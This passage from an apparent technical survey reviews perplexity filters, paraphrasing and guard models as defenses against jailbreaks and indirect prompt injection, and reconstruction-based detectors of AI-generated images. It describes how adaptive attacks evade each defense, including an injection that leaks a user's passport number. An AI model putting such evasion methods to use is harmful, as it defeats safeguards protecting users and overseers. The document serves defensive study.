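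Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, which has little to do with its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples scored with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only from 137 to 237, while a harmless typo, "This film is goodd", raises it to 1,045.

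### Filters against machine-made suffixes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that jailbreaks models by appending an automatically optimized string to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish, so a perplexity filter was an obvious countermeasure.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, made 1,407 attack prompts with this program and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts, especially short phrases and text with code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words, scored ten times higher than the attacks. A threshold on perplexity alone would therefore reject many harmless prompts.

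To fix this, they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, since the attack prompts were long and the most improbable ordinary prompts were short. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. The paper reports no false positive rate, but its combined scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary test prompts. The classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks. Unlike MagNet, which learns only from normal data, it needs examples of the attack for training, and its length feature suits attacks that append a long string.

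Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold without attack examples. They used the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plain harmful requests, which a model should refuse without help from a filter. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with optimized suffixes on each of five models. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions when it scored the whole prompt and 8.9% when it scored windows of ten tokens. With windows, it flagged 16% for one model. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject one request in ten, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defenses.

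Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the filter, by adding perplexity to the quantity the attack minimizes, as Carlini and Wagner had done with MagNet's detector scores. The new suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and by then they worked hardly better than a plain request with no suffix. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to swap whole tokens, so it is much harder to meet both goals with text. Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers, but warned that better text optimizers could change this.

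### Later tests of perplexity filters

Fluent attacks get past perplexity filters, because their wording is about as predictable as that of ordinary prompts.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how much a filter helps against indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or calendar entry that an AI assistant reads for its user. The researchers used three automated attacks that try to make Gemini leak the user's passport number. Beam Search produces strings of odd tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce natural language. The researchers set the filter to a 1% false positive rate. The table gives the success rate of the best text that each attack found for Gemini 2.0, with and without the filter during the attacker's search.

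| Defense | Model the attacker searched on | Beam Search | Actor Critic | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended | 98.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | Undefended | 97.8% | 65.4% | 99.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Defended | 68.0% | 75.0% | 62.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Undefended | 17.6% | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Defended | 4.8% | 31.2% | 95.2% |

The filter barely reduced the success of two of the attacks, even though the attacker had not taken it into account. In earlier tests on two versions of Gemini 1.5, it had caught 75% and 69% of the Beam Search texts and none of the natural-language ones. An attacker needs only one text that passes, which is probably why the best Beam Search text still succeeded 97.8% of the time. Two of the attacks succeeded less often when the attacker searched with the filter in place. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give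 an attack program poor feedback, so the lower success rates are not evidence that the filter is robust. They also warn that the filter may raise many false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* Their attack assembled fluent prompts and took each safeguard into account. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, and a windowed likelihood filter made no measurable difference. A guard model, a separate network trained to judge prompts and responses against a safety policy, cut the success rate to 3%, though a second type of attack still succeeded 19% of the time.

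Another safeguard in the same test scored prompts using Vicuna's internal activations. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the harmless range. Replacing perplexity with a more meaningful score therefore doesn't help if the attacker can compute the new score too.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, report that a perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 tests with fluent jailbreaks. This result is less informative than it looks, because they define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. But their collection shows that such prompts are easy to find, since they took all 100 from public sources and did not tailor them to any defense.

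False alarms also remain a problem. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity guard handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 98% for the guard model Llama Guard.

Perplexity filters remain in use because they need little compute. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* page describes two perplexity checks in its NeMo Guardrails software. One relates a prompt's length to its perplexity, and the other measures the perplexity of the prompt's beginning and end. Both use a version of GPT-2, and NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* guide recommends them as a fast alternative that takes less compute than having a large language model check every prompt.

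Researchers also use perplexity to define which attacks a threat model allows. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens and sets a limit that 99.9% of natural text satisfies. This limit serves the same purpose as a limit on distortion in attacks on images.

### Paraphrasing as a reformer

Jain and colleagues also tested a text version of MagNet's reformer, in which a second language model paraphrases each prompt before the protected model answers it. Ideally, the paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but drops the exact tokens that an optimized suffix depends on.

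When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts, the suffix attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, another open model, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for plain requests. ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which gave extra protection. But paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco, likely in part because ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it.

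The paraphraser is a language model that an attacker can manipulate. Jain and colleagues used the parameters of a different paraphraser to find a prompt that made it output all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They expect this to be much harder without access to the parameters.

An attacker doesn't always need such access. TAP uses only Gemini's responses, yet its success rate against paraphrasing rose from 77.4% to 95.2% when the attacker searched with the defense in place. The success rate of Beam Search, whose odd strings depend on exact tokens, fell to 4.8%. A good paraphrase preserves a prompt's meaning, so it also preserves an attack that works through that meaning. Similarly, MagNet's reformer could fail to remove adversarial changes that its autoencoder could reproduce.

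The strongest defense in Shi and colleagues' tests is a separate model that receives only the user's request and the action Gemini proposes, not the attacker's text, and checks whether the action fits the request. If the user asked for a summary, for example, sending an email does not fit. Attacks designed against this check succeeded at most 3% of the time. The check can fail when the attacker wants something similar to what the user asked for, such as forwarding emails to a different address.

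### Low reconstruction error as a sign of a generated image

Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that an autoencoder's decoder turns into an image. The autoencoder can usually reconstruct such an image more accurately than a photograph, because the image came from its own decoder. A detector can therefore label an image as generated when its reconstruction error is low.

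AEROBLADE runs the image through the generator's autoencoder and measures the difference with LPIPS, the measure of perceived difference that Kassis and colleagues used to limit their smooth attack. Two newer detectors, HFI and RDD, correct for simple backgrounds, which any autoencoder copies well. HFI subtracts the error on a blurred copy of the image, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. These three detectors need no training. DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn the image into noise and back, then trains a classifier on the remaining differences. LaRE² adds noise to an image's compressed code once and trains a classifier on the error in predicting that noise.

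This rule is easier to defeat than MagNet's, because a forger only has to raise the reconstruction error, while an attacker on MagNet has to fool a classifier and keep the error low. In the plane from the MagNet example, suppose that generated images lie on the horizontal axis and photographs lie off it, with $|b|$ around 0.1. The detector labels an input as generated if its error $|b|$ is below 0.05. Moving a generated image from $(0.3, 0)$ to $(0.3, 0.1)$ makes it pass as a photograph.

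### Attacks that raise the error

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested two versions of this attack on AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. With encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}$, the attacker looks for a change $\eta$ within an L-infinity limit that maximizes one of

$$\|\mathcal{E}(x) - \mathcal{E}(x+\eta)\|_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x+\eta,\; \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\eta))\big)$$

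The first moves the image's code as far as possible from the original code. The second directly raises the reconstruction error. Both use PGD with 20 steps.

The test used 300 images from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 real photographs, and only the generated images were altered. Before the attack, detection was reliable when the autoencoder suited the generator. With changes of 3 or 4 steps out of 255 per color value, the AUC of every detector fell to 0.5 or less. The second version of the attack was more effective, but its changes were more visible.

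A detector of this kind works best with the autoencoder of the generator that made the image. The forger often has that autoencoder, whereas MagNet's defenders could at least try to keep theirs secret. The attack also worked when the forger used a different autoencoder from the detector's. It still worked after JPEG compression and blurring, although very light compression helped the detectors slightly.

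Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE using an adaptive form of PGD with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They tested each detector on four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. DIRE had been nearly perfect on unaltered images from the generator it was trained on. Under attack, the accuracy of all three detectors fell to nearly 0%, because generated images passed as real and real photographs passed as generated. The attack on DIRE computed gradients with the adjoint method, whose inexact gradients had made DiffPure look too robust. Inexact gradients can only weaken an attack, so DIRE's near-0% accuracy can't be due to them.

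They then built the altered images on one detector and tested them on another that used a different method and different training images. Average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors gave nearly all the images the same label, so this doesn't mean that half the forgeries passed. AEROBLADE labeled every image of pure noise as real, while a version of DIRE labeled every one as generated. Confusing that version of DIRE would therefore not help someone pass off a generated image as real, but it would let someone discredit a real photograph.

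An attacker who can compute the statistic used by a perplexity filter or an image detector, or approximate it with a similar model, can thus often change the input until it passes. Adding a second threshold to reject unusually high errors, as MagNet does, would probably not help an image detector much, because a forger could stop raising the error once it matched that of an ordinary photograph.

### Purification and adversarial training

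Jiang and colleagues tried to protect the detectors with diffusion purification, using the generator that had made each set of images. In most cases, accuracy on attacked images stayed near 50%. Purification also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 53.8% for AEROBLADE and 51.1% for LaRE². A purified photograph is partly the output of a diffusion model, so purification removes the difference that these detectors measure.

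Adversarial training gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy after training, with attacks of up to 8/255.

| Generator | DIRE, unaltered | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², unaltered | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| Flux | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute DIRE's failure to how small reconstruction errors are. The attack changed DIRE's error map by about 90% of the map's own size, which leaves little for a classifier to learn from. But their adversarial training altered the error maps directly instead of the images, because differentiating through the diffusion model at every training step would have taken too much computation. Adversarial training on the images might do better. The one strong result is LaRE²'s 90.3% on Flux.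 Its classifier also receives the image itself, so it may have learned to rely less on the reconstruction error.

Demchenko and colleagues left a second score in RDD out of their main experiments. It measures how well the generator's diffusion model can denoise the image's compressed code. On 100 unaltered Midjourney images, this score was barely better than guessing. It improved as the attack grew stronger, however, and it made the complete detector harder to defeat, mainly against the first version of the attack. Neither version took this score into account, but the diffusion model that computes it is also differentiable, so a forger could include the score in what the attack optimizes.
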